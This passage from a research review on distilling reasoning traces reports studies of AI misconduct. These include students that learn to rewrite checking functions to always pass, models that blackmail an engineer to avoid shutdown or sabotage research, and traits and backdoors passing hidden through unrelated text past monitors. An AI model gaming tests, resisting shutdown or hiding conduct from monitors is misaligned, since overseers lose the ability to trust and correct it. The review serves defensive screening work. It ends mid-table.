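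The researchers applied this to 84,396 traces from 12 open models, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. More accurate models tended to write traces that were slightly less useful to weak readers (rank correlation −0.39, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked eleventh for transfer utility. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first and DeepSeek-R1 third, and both wrote long, repetitive traces.

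The traces people prefer therefore seem to differ from the ones that help weak models. Human participants rated DeepSeek-R1's raw traces lowest of the four formats, yet these traces help a weak model more than most because they spell out so much. A summary that people like might omit steps that a small monitor model needs.

Higher transfer utility was also associated with better monitoring in some subjects. The researchers planted errors in some traces and asked weak models to judge whether each trace was right or wrong. In mathematics, the weak models raised far fewer false alarms on traces from models with high transfer utility, with a rank correlation of 0.90. In logic puzzles, they also raised fewer false alarms on such traces but did not find more errors. In science, the relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for length, presumably because a small model can't verify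 a fact it doesn't know. The task was to spot wrong answers, which are easier to define than misconduct, and the correlations do not show that raising a model's transfer utility would make it easier to monitor.

Developers choosing a teacher may have to trade accuracy against legibility. Li and colleagues got more accurate students from gpt-oss-120b than from DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek-R1's traces are much easier for a weak model to follow. A student also doesn't necessarily inherit its teacher's legibility. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, ranked tenth for legibility, seven places below its teacher. Developers who pick a teacher for its legible traces should therefore measure the legibility of the student's traces too.

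Standard reward models are little help in finding such traces. Roytburg and colleagues scored traces with three of them, and the scores were almost unrelated to transfer utility among problems that every model had solved.

### Selecting readable traces or rewarding readability

A developer who wants readable reasoning can reward the student for it during training, or choose readable traces in advance and train on those. Some safety researchers consider the second option reasonable. They accept that rewarding a model for never mentioning its cheating would backfire, but see less danger in preferring traces that use words in their ordinary senses. They would rather do this by SFT than by reward, because the SFT training set is fixed and the student cannot keep searching for new ways to satisfy the judge.

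The counterargument, raised earlier, is that a student may copy only the appearance of clarity. The evidence above supports this. Qwen3-4B picked up its teacher's style from 270 examples, and the iGSM model's derivations kept the form of valid ones after they had stopped being valid.

Some critics of training on traces still accept limited use of it. One view is that traces give developers a rare chance to influence why a model acts as well as what it does, so developers should use them to shape important things, such as the model's goals, rather than for tidiness. On this view, the training should come early, while the model understands little about its own situation, and should be light and confined to a few domains. It should also favour things the model already sometimes writes, by selecting among its traces instead of rewriting them.

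Rewriting traces to make them readable can hide more shortcuts than selecting the most readable ones. Suppose a teacher model uses a forbidden shortcut to solve 100 problems, and 40 of its traces mention the shortcut. A developer keeps the most readable half. If readability is unrelated to whether a trace mentions the shortcut, about 20 of the 50 remaining traces will mention it, and the rate stays at 40%. If the traces that mention it tend to be messy, perhaps only 10 of them remain, and the rate falls to 20%. A rewriting model that keeps only the steps needed for the answer could remove all 40 mentions.

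Choosing traces is also the more limited intervention, since keeping half of them can at most double the share of any one kind. But repeating the selection on each new student would compound the effect, as with outcome filtering.

If a developer has to rewrite traces, they can reduce the risk by controlling what the rewriter sees. *CoT-Proxy* gave its summariser the teacher's reasoning but not the action that followed, so the summariser could not invent a justification for the action. It also told the summariser to keep any uncertainty as stated. With any rewriting method, the developer can count how often the traces mention doubts, guesses or shortcuts before and after the rewrite. If the count drops sharply, the student will learn from traces that omit many of those the teacher recorded.

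All of this requires a teacher whose reasoning is readable, and commercial services usually show only a summary. OpenAI has also made the hidden reasoning harder to extract. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract the hidden reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

A model can learn from a teacher whose reasoning is hidden. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on GPT-5.6 Luna's actions and the reasoning summaries that OpenAI provides. Its score on AppWorld rose from 7.3% to 48.2%, well above what it reached with the weaker open teacher. Its score on SWE-bench rose from 2.7% to 27.8%, though there they used a larger training set and kept only successful attempts. They caution that a provider's terms may restrict such training. The developer sees the teacher's actions and a brief explanation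 of them, but can't check that explanation against the underlying reasoning. Developers who need to read the teacher's traces have to use an open model or one of their own.

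## Screening traces for conduct the student should not learn

A developer who can read the teacher's traces can remove the bad ones before the student copies them. The simplest screen is outcome filtering. A stricter one adds a hidden check that the teacher could not tamper with. A person or a model can also read each trace, and the developer can check which model wrote it and how that model was trained. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, misconduct got past all four screens.

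### Cheating that passes the check

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in which cheating is easy to do and easy to measure. The task is based on the number game Countdown and gives the model two Python files. `solution.py` contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and `test.py` contains a function that checks the answer. The model returns edited versions of both files. It can fill in the blank honestly, change the numbers or the target to make the problem easier, or rewrite the checking function so that it always returns `True`.

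The researchers score each attempt in two ways:

- The *proxy reward* is 1 if the returned `test.py` accepts the returned solution, and 0 otherwise.
- The *true reward* is 1 if the answer reaches the original target using each of the original numbers exactly once, and 0 otherwise.

An attempt is a hack if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. Training used the proxy reward and a small reward for correct formatting, but not the true reward, which most developers would not have.

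The teacher, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote about 16,000 traces. Khalifa and colleagues kept the 15,599 that earned the proxy reward. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190 traces, were hacks. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it could not find a solution.

One of the resulting students had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It tried a few combinations, wrote that an exhaustive search had failed, and replaced the checking function with one that accepts any answer. The problem was solvable, since 83 − 10 − 96 ÷ 6 = 57.

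### Students that cheat only after reward training

The researchers first trained eight small open models on reward alone. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat, while the others got better at the puzzles. The researchers then trained the other six on the 15,599 traces with SFT and repeated the reward training.

After SFT, the students hardly cheated at all, so a developer who tested them then would have found nothing wrong. Within 100 steps of reward training, several began exploiting the check. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached peak hacking rates of 80% to 90% during training, and their true scores fell as they cheated more. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96.3% of problems when it always chose its most likely next token, and on 85.0% with ordinary random sampling.

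Other students were less affected, with Llama-3.1-8B staying near zero throughout and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B staying below 20%. Differences between model families also appear in EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. After SFT on examples of hacking, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalised the hacking to new problems much more readily than Qwen3 models did.

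To find out whether the resistant students had seen too few hacks, Khalifa and colleagues built training sets in which 5%, 10% or 20% of the traces were hacks and the rest were honest. Each set had 2,000 traces, which kept the amount of training the same. In all three small models tested, hacking started latest with the 5% set. With that set, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at a hacking rate of about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%, compared with 45% to 52% for both models with the larger shares. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% with every set.

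Llama-3.2-3B learned little hacking from about 190 hacks among 15,599 traces, yet it learned to hack from only 100 among 2,000. The share of bad traces seems to matter more than the number. Developers should not conclude that a small share is safe, though, because Khalifa and colleagues note that earlier work on deliberately poisoned data found the reverse. In that work, a roughly fixed number of bad samples was enough, whatever the size of the dataset.

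The behaviour also spread to other programming tasks. The researchers showed the models up to three tests for each problem and hid the rest. They then used a judge model, which agreed moderately to substantially with human labels, to check for cheating in the solutions that passed the visible tests.

| Model | HumanEval, before any training | HumanEval, after SFT and reward | LeetCode problems, after SFT and reward |
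|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | not stated | 17% | 10% |

Qwen3-8B cheated in only 3% of its passing HumanEval solutions after SFT, so nearly all of its increase came during reward training. On Countdown, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always cheated by rewriting the checking function, while on HumanEval the models wrote code that returned the expected answers to the visible tests. One function that should have added up squares returned 6 for the first test, 14 for the second and 0 for anything else. The comparison has no student trained on clean traces, so it does not show how much of the spread came from the 1.2% and how much from the reward training. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had learned to cheat without the traces.

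### Checking the true result

With a hidden true check, the developer can remove every hack, including those with innocent-looking traces. Khalifa and colleagues did this for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, their most susceptible student, and then ran the same reward training. Hacking stayed near zero during that training, and the student solved about 78% of the problems honestly, the best result of any method they tried. A strict instruction not to tamper with the tests also suppressed the cheating, but the student then solved no problems honestly.

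Removing about 190 of the 15,599 traces therefore changed the result from a model that almost always cheated to one that almost never did. The check was also practical, because the researchers had to run it only once on a fixed set of traces. On most real tasks nobody can compute the true reward exactly, but a partial substitute is often available. Every hack in Countdown-Code involved editing something the model should have left alone, so a program that compares the files before and after would have caught them all.

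Clean traces do not guarantee that a later reward stage will be safe, since two of the eight models learned to cheat without any SFT. A trace with an honest result can still be bad to copy.

### Honest answers that still teach cheating

ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, produced a student that cheated more after training only on honest solutions. They used simple coding problems for which the prompt listed several tests, one of them wrong. A model could pass the wrong test only by writing a special case for it, which counted as a hack. The procedure had three steps:

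1. GPT-4o-mini solved the problems under an instruction to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing the code. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. The researchers removed every hack. They drew ten solutions to each problem and picked an honest one where they could, used a judge model to discard any remaining hacks, and then checked by hand, which caught two or three that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples.
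3. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples with the instruction deleted.

The trained model hacked significantly more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. Training on the same honest examples with the instruction left in place reduced the hacking rate.

The most likely cause is the reasoning that came before the honest code. The model mentioned the tests in half of the 146 traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20%. In one problem, a test expected the smallest of 10, 20 and 0 to be 20. The model noticed the error and considered adding a condition to get around it, then wrote the correct function. With the instruction deleted, a student that copies this trace learns to think about satisfying the tests without being asked to, which may lead to a hack on a later problem.

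After training on GPT-4o-mini's examples, GPT-4o hacked more than before. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less, perhaps because they had more to learn about rejecting hacks than about considering them. In every model, however, deleting the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it.

The researchers also report that training on honest examples without the instruction caused nearly as much hacking as training on hacks alone. That comparison makes the effect look larger than it is, because the training on hacks kept the instruction asking for them. The model could therefore have learned to cheat only on request.

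Several experiments that would show whether the traces are responsible are missing, such as training on the code without the traces, or rewriting the traces so that they no longer discuss the tests. Repeated runs would show how much the result varies. ariana_azarbal and colleagues saw the effect only in this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they do not think it explains why frontier models hack today. The effect is still a good reason for a developer to generate traces under the same prompt that the student will train on, and to screen the reasoning as well as the result.

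### What a judge can find

Reading the examples works well as a screen when the bad ones are openly bad. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers to 18.7% of unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They then used several methods to pick 6,000 examples to remove, and retrained the model each time.

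| How they chose what to remove | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Probe on the model's internal activations | 76% | 2.7% |
| Judge model reading each example | 97% | 0.0% |

The judge missed 163 bad examples, which made up 2.7% of the remaining set. That is more than twice the share of hacks in Countdown-Code, where the damage appeared only after reward training. Rosser and Lee did no reward training, so their 0.0% result does not show that the missed examples were harmless.

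The same methods mostly failed on an ordinary training set. Rosser and Lee trained OLMo-3 7B, an open model, on 25,000 examples from its own SFT data and tried to remove seven habits, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with words like "feeling" or "concern". Removing the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible for this habit did not reduce it. Deleting every bold marker from the training text did not make the model use less bold type either. Filtering clearly changed only the model's refusals of harmful requests.

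Rosser and Lee suspect that most of these habits were present before SFT, and that any training on chat-style answers brings them out. Training on coding problems alone had much the same effect. If they are right, a developer cannot remove such habits by filtering examples of them out of the traces, because those examples did not cause them.

### Replacing a trace instead of deleting it

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* describes how filtering can also fail for more serious conduct. The researchers trained the pre-SFT version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data, with answers written by the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. The student picked up two of its teacher's traits, blackmailing people in a contrived test scenario and doubting that the year was 2026. These traits mostly did not appear when the answers were the original OLMo ones, written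 by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

For each trait, the researchers found a small group of prompts that mattered most. For confusion about dates, these were 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, these were 540 prompts where a model played a role. The researchers then tried two treatments on each group.

| Treatment of the group | Effect on the trait |
|---|---|
| Delete the prompts and their answers | Almost none |
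| Keep the prompts, but use the OLMo answers | The trait disappeared |

A plausible explanation is that deletion leaves the student with no example of how to behave in those situations, so it relies on what it learned from the teacher's other answers. Replacing the deleted answer with one from a better-behaved teacher supplies that example. Replacement does not work for every trait, however, since a third trait, expressing distress after repeated criticism, depended little on the teacher.

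Google DeepMind found that pretraining and SFT together account for most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties, and that reward training changed those properties less than the team had expected. The team does not claim that this applies to other models. If it does, screening the SFT data matters even for a developer who uses a lot of reward training.

Researchers are developing better ways to search a training set. In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda present GradDiff, a method that can identify a planted trait without being told what to look for. They tested it on data sets in which another group had hidden a trait, which is easier to confirm than a trait that nobody planted.

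### Motivated reasoning without a violation

A judge may also find nothing to object to in motivated reasoning, because each sentence may be defensible on its own. A model reasons this way when it favours an answer from the start and builds a case for it, stressing the reasons on one side and playing down those on the other.

On 30 November 2026, koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, reported that students can learn this habit through SFT. The teacher was a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained to favour gambles, which sometimes rationalised its choices. It wrote reasoning and answers for three sets of prompts:

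- dilemmas in which the model was free to take either the gamble or a guaranteed outcome;
- dilemmas with a rule that required the guaranteed outcome;
- a mixture of 90% everyday tasks and 10% dilemmas with that rule.

The original Qwen3.5-9B answered the same prompts as a second teacher, which gave six students to compare, three from each teacher. Students of the gambling teacher learned to rationalise breaking the rule. This could happen even when they trained on the first set, where no answer broke any rule, so a screen for violations would have removed nothing. Gemma 4 12B and DeepSeek's distilled Llama model also picked up the habit, so the teacher and student need not come from the same family.

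This supports the earlier warning about students of reward-trained teachers, though the evidence so far comes from one teacher with one deliberately trained preference. A student of a capable general-purpose model might inherit much less, or several biases that nobody thought to test for.

Developers with access to the teacher's internal activations may be able to detect conduct that the text does not reveal. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring one option. The models sometimes switched to that option and wrote a justification that never mentioned the hint. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's activations, could identify such cases even when they were hard to spot from the trace. To screen training data this way, a developer would have to run the probes while the teacher writes the traces, or feed the finished traces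 back through the teacher.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A trait is hardest for a reader to screen out when the text has no visible connection to it. Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 that a student can learn a trait from such text, and called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They remove anything that refers to cats and train a student on the numbers. The student sometimes begins to name the cat as its favourite animal, even though it never saw the instruction.

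Cloud and colleagues' explanation assumes that the teacher and student began with the same parameters. Under suitable conditions, a small update that makes the student match the teacher on any text then also moves the student's parameters in the teacher's direction. The student may therefore come to resemble the teacher in ways unrelated to the text. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a finding that this transfer depends on the rare tokens where teachers with different traits would have written different things. Excluding these tokens from training mostly removed the effect.

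The size of the effect depends heavily on whether the teacher and student share a base model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on the same million number sequences, written by a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model with a preference for cats. The student built on the same Qwen model named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student did so in only a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training.

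Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separated the things two models can have in common. They used Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models whose developers have released many variants. The control students trained on numbers from a teacher with no special preference. The table shows how often the real students favoured their teacher's preferred animal more strongly than any control did, and how much the animal's probability rose in those cases.

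| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer does not require a shared base model, but it is far stronger with one. The researchers also saw transfer when they trained all of a small model's parameters, which is evidence against the claim that the effect is a by-product of LoRA.

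Abilities and backdoors can pass to a student this way, as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy and then answered unrelated instructions. A student built on the same model got better at counting letters after training on those answers, though it remained far below its teacher. A Nemotron student learned essentially nothing, scoring 9.5% compared with 9.3% for its control. *Beyond Owls* also reports transferring backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger.

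The obvious defence, using a teacher from another model family, offers less protection for reasoning traces than for lists of numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between families through filtered prose, which can carry a much wider range of meaning than numbers. The Gemini student also inherited its traits from a teacher with different starting parameters.

Paraphrasing may help. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which paraphrasing the data or shuffling the numbers destroyed the hidden signal. But the protection is incomplete. Tang and colleagues replaced each number in the teacher's lists with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo.

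On-policy distillation makes screening even harder, because the student writes the text and a reader has nothing from the teacher to check. Tang and colleagues found that the teacher's preferences still transferred to the student this way, and in fewer training steps than with SFT on numbers. Training on a few hundred distinct texts, each used several times, produced about 90% of the transfer seen with 20,000 texts.

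This creates a problem for Redwood Research's plan to distil a reward-trained model into its own base model. Using the same base limits forgetting, but hidden traits should also pass most easily between models that share one. A developer who suspects the teacher of serious misconduct should probably use a student with a different base and accept some loss of skill. If forgetting is the main concern, the shared base is the better choice. No experiment has measured both effects in the same students.

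### A screening procedure

No single screen covers all these cases, but a developer can combine them in an order that puts the cheap and reliable checks first.

1. Test the teacher for each kind of misconduct that matters, and find out how it learned to reason. In the Gemini experiments, the students' scores for blackmail and date confusion tended to follow their teachers', so a teacher that misbehaves in tests is a poor choice even if its traces look clean.
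2. Generate the traces under the prompt that the student will train on. Deleting an instruction afterwards does not delete its effect on the reasoning.
3. Keep the checking code out of the teacher's reach, or compare every file before and after. Score each answer against the original problem and some hidden tests, and remove all the hacks. Removing only those whose traces admit the tampering would favour silent tampering, as the earlier filtering example showed.
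4. Have a judge model read every remaining trace for plans to satisfy the check and for arguments bent towards a favoured answer. Plant some known bad traces among them to measure how many it catches.
5. Replace each flagged trace with one from a better-behaved teacher, so that the problem stays in the training set.
6. Have people read a random sample of what is left.
7. Train a trial student and test it, then give a copy a few hundred steps of reward training in an environment where cheating is possible, and test it again. Do the same with a student of a second teacher. If only one of them misbehaves, its teacher's traces are the likely cause.

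The fourth step involves a difficult judgement about traces in which the teacher considers a hack and rejects it. The perfect-labels experiment suggests that such traces can encourage hacking. But removing them all could teach the student to leave such thoughts out of its trace, so a monitor would not see them. Until someone tests this directly, it is safer to avoid prompts that provoke these thoughts, and to keep any such traces that still occur if they give a clear reason for rejecting the hack.

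### How many traces to read

Suppose a share p of the traces is bad and a person reads n of them, chosen at random. The chance that the sample contains no bad trace is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the reader needs

n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − p)

For p = 1% this gives 299 traces. A reader who recognises only half of the bad traces needs to read twice as many, because the effective rate falls to 0.5%.

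| Share of bad traces | Sample if the reader catches all of them | Sample if the reader catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

At the reading speed assumed earlier for Griot and colleagues' traces, one person would need about 25 hours to read 299 raw traces. The developer can save time by focusing on traces where cheating is likely. The teacher in Countdown-Code cheated when it could not find a solution, so cheating probably clusters on hard problems. If it all fell in the hardest fifth of the set, an overall rate of 1% would be 5% there, and 59 traces from that fifth would be enough. A smaller random sample from the rest would guard against the guess being wrong.

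Finding one bad trace shows that the set is contaminated but reveals little about how badly. Estimating a rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point takes roughly 1,500 traces. Finding no bad traces in 299 rules out only rates above about 1%, and a rate of 1.2% was enough to make Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheat habitually once reward training began. A developer who plans to follow imitation with reward training should aim for 0.1% or less. Confirming that by hand means reading about 3,000 traces without finding a bad one, so automatic checks have to do most of the screening, with people reading enough traces to measure what those checks miss.

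## Teaching safe conduct through written reasons

Besides screening out conduct that a student should not copy, a developer can add conduct worth copying. One way to do this resembles the perfect-labels experiment, in which the deleted instruction encouraged cheating and left the student with bad habits. If the deleted text is a safety policy instead, the student may pick up good habits.

### Deliberative alignment

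OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company did this for o1 and its other early reasoning models:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Collect prompts that raise safety questions and sort them by category. Put the policy for that category in the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation), and have the model write a trace and an answer.
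3. Score the results with a reward model that can read the policy, and keep the good ones.
4. Delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the traces and answers.
5. Continue with reward training, using the same reward model.

The traces cite the policy and apply it to the request, so the loss in step 4 covers the policy's content as well as the final decision. Earlier methods used a written policy only to label answers as good or bad, so the model had to work out the rules from the labels.

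In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple letter cipher how to take payments for a pornographic website without the police being able to trace them. o1 decodes the message, identifies that the user wants to evade the police, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses.

Steps 3 and 5 both select on a score, so this counts as a mixed recipe under the earlier audit. OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time, and refused harmless requests less often. It says imitation gives the model a strong initial tendency to reason safely, and reward training teaches it to use its trace more effectively. But the announcement gives scores only for the finished o1, and the models it was compared with did not write long traces, so the comparison can't show how much each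 stage added.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, later tested a version of the imitation stage by itself. They trained two open models on short conversations in which the assistant reasoned and behaved as a written specification required. They then tested each model as a company's email agent. The agent discovers that it may be replaced, and it can leak company data or endanger an employee to prevent this. Training on chat also reduced misconduct in this agent work, but much more in Qwen3-32B (from 54% to 14%) than in Qwen2.5-32B (from 68% to 48%).

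Two further papers suggest why the method can fall short. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) tested seven teachers and six students and found an alignment gap however capable the teacher was. It attributes unsafe behaviour to the student's base model. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) argues that a list of rules is too rigid because the safe choice often depends on the situation. It therefore teaches models to reason from past cases as well as from rules.

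*On Deliberative Alignment*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, considers the method excellent for teaching a model which requests to refuse, but alarming as a developer's main approach to alignment. It argues that consulting the rules will help a model that broadly shares its developer's aims make fewer mistakes, but may only make a model with different aims better at pursuing them within the rules' wording. The commentary also points out that models both write and judge the training data, so an error in the starting model could grow without a person correcting it. These are arguments rather than experimental results, but they concern how a model behaves when nobody has asked it for anything harmful, which tests of refusal can't measure.

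### Copying refusals and copying reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied this question in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). The company had earlier tested models from several developers in fictional dilemmas, and some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The new study used three such tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

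The researchers concluded that the model misbehaved mostly because nearly all of its safety training was ordinary chat, without the tools an agent uses. They think that in an unfamiliar setting, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in such stories tend to act. In one sabotage test, the model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

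They then fine-tuned the model on several sets of examples.

| What Claude Sonnet 4 copied | Size of the set | Misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in scenarios like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasons, in similar scenarios | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
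| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without the final rewrite | not stated | 19% |

For the first set, Claude generated scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a rival AI. A judge model kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined to use it. Every example showed the right action in a situation very similar to the tests, yet misconduct fell by only a third. Selecting transcripts by their scores from Anthropic's usual preference model, which rates answers in reward training, was even less effective.

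For the next set, the researchers gave the model an extra instruction while it wrote its responses, then deleted the instruction before training. The most effective instruction told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception, and argue openly against rules it found unjust while leaving the final decision to people. The judge again kept only transcripts with good conduct.

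The two sets therefore differed mainly in the reasoning the assistant wrote before reaching the same decision. In a transcript from the first set, an assistant that schedules ship repairs discusses vessel safety and its rival's poor record at length, then briefly rules out sabotage. In a transcript from the second set, an assistant whose rival is being judged by the same unfair measure considers its obligations. It notes that changing the performance data would falsify records, and plans to document the unfairness and raise it through the proper channels. Results were similar when the researchers cut every set to 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples does not explain the difference.

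In a variant that reversed the procedure, the researchers placed an instruction to stop at nothing before well-behaved responses during training, which reduced misconduct further. The perfect-labels experiment had a similar result when the instruction stayed in the prompt.

### Advice as training data

The smallest set in the table was also the least like the tests. In these conversations a user faces the dilemma, and the assistant has no tools and nothing at stake. In one, a power grid's security architect wants to let automated defences act on more of the network without human approval, because recent attacks have moved faster than the staff. The assistant declines to pick a threshold. It asks whether anyone has fixed the cause of an earlier automated blackout, suggests letting the defences take easily reversed actions more freely, and says the people responsible for the grid should decide.

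To write these conversations, Claude first drew up scenarios from sections of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should think and behave. It drafted and revised the user's message, then answered it under an instruction to follow the constitution. A new instance of Claude then read the conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to follow that section more closely.

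Leaving out the revision of the user's message made little difference, and misconduct was 2%. Leaving out the final rewrite raised misconduct to 19%, close to the untrained model's 22%. Ethical subject matter therefore helped little by itself, and the quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4 did the writing, so the student learned from a model that was no stronger than itself but could see the constitution.

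The model trained on the advice also had the best overall score on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on 30 and 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Training on scenarios close to a test can therefore improve a model's results on that test without removing much of its misbehaviour elsewhere.

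A small set is also easier to check. One person could read 3 million tokens in about 160 hours, assuming the reading speed used earlier and roughly three-quarters of a word per token. The 85-million-token set would take about 4,500 hours, or more than two working years.

### Documents, stories and later reward training

The researchers also tried teaching the constitution through text that contained no demonstrations at all. Claude wrote imitation blog posts, podcast transcripts and academic papers that discussed the constitution, along with fictional stories about AIs that behaved well. They trained a base model on these documents and then on ordinary chat. With a large, well-constructed set that emphasised the stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. (These models had different starting points from the one in the table.)

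The stories could describe a character's motives as well as its actions. Many showed an AI calmly handling criticism or an awkward conversation. They were not about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the emphasis on psychological health mattered, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked as well.

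To test whether such gains last, the researchers trained four versions of a smaller, Claude Haiku-class model. One had only generic fine-tuning. They trained the other three on documents about the constitution, then trained one of these on generic examples, one on high-quality examples of harmless conduct, and one on answers to questions about the model's values. All four then went through reward training in environments that targeted harmlessness. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage and continued to improve.

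That is encouraging, but the reward training reinforced the earlier lessons. It gave the model no incentive to cheat, unlike the environment in Countdown-Code, which brought out hacking that the students had picked up from filtered traces. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack rewards in environments that encourage it. Every improved version in the persistence test also used documents, so the test does not show that the effects of the 3 million tokens of advice would have lasted without them.

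The study shows only a limited amount about imitating traces, because the reasons were in the visible answers. All the sets in the table had extended thinking switched off, so the student never copied a private reasoning trace. This avoids direct pressure on the trace, although *CoT-Proxy* found that training on outputs can still change how a model reasons. The researchers have also used the same prompts in reward training, with suitable rewards, and report similar effects. They chose SFT for most experiments because it let them try many versions of the data quickly. The study is strong evidence for teaching reasons along with conduct, but it gives no particular reason to prefer imitation to reward.

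### Why a demonstration may not be enough

A good action can follow from many principles, and a model that copies only the action may learn the wrong one. Li, Wichers and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on documents that explained an assistant's cheese preferences by a liking for affordable things, and another copy on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant expressed these preferences, for example for cream cheese over Brie. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

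They call the extra stage model spec midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning and uses documents about the model's specification. In the email-agent test, adding it to fine-tuning cut misconduct to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and 7% in Qwen3-32B, compared with 48% and 14% for the imitation stage of deliberative alignment. The combination beat that baseline even when the fine-tuning examples contained no traces, so a developer can teach reasons this way without supplying traces for the student to imitate. The advantage may shrink with more data, since Qwen3-32B did about as well by imitating traces alone when the researchers increased the number of fine-tuning examples to as many as 80,000.

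The content of the specification also mattered. After training on bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its safety policies to justify a harmful act 20% of the time. Explaining the values behind each rule reduced the rate to 2%, while adding detailed sub-rules of the same total length reduced it to 12%. Because the teacher model can only pass on reasons it has, a developer who follows OpenAI's recipe would benefit from a policy that explains its rules.

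### Where safety traces did poorly

Results from smaller models are less favourable to imitation. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) fine-tuned open reasoning models on three public collections of safety traces (STAR-1, SafeChain and R2D-R1) and compared them with models trained with reward on the STAR-1 prompts. They tested safety with AttaQ, which gives a score from 0 to 1, and AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses risky requests. Higher scores are safer on both.

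| Training | DeepSeek distilled 7B: AttaQ | AIR-Bench | AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B: AttaQ | AIR-Bench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
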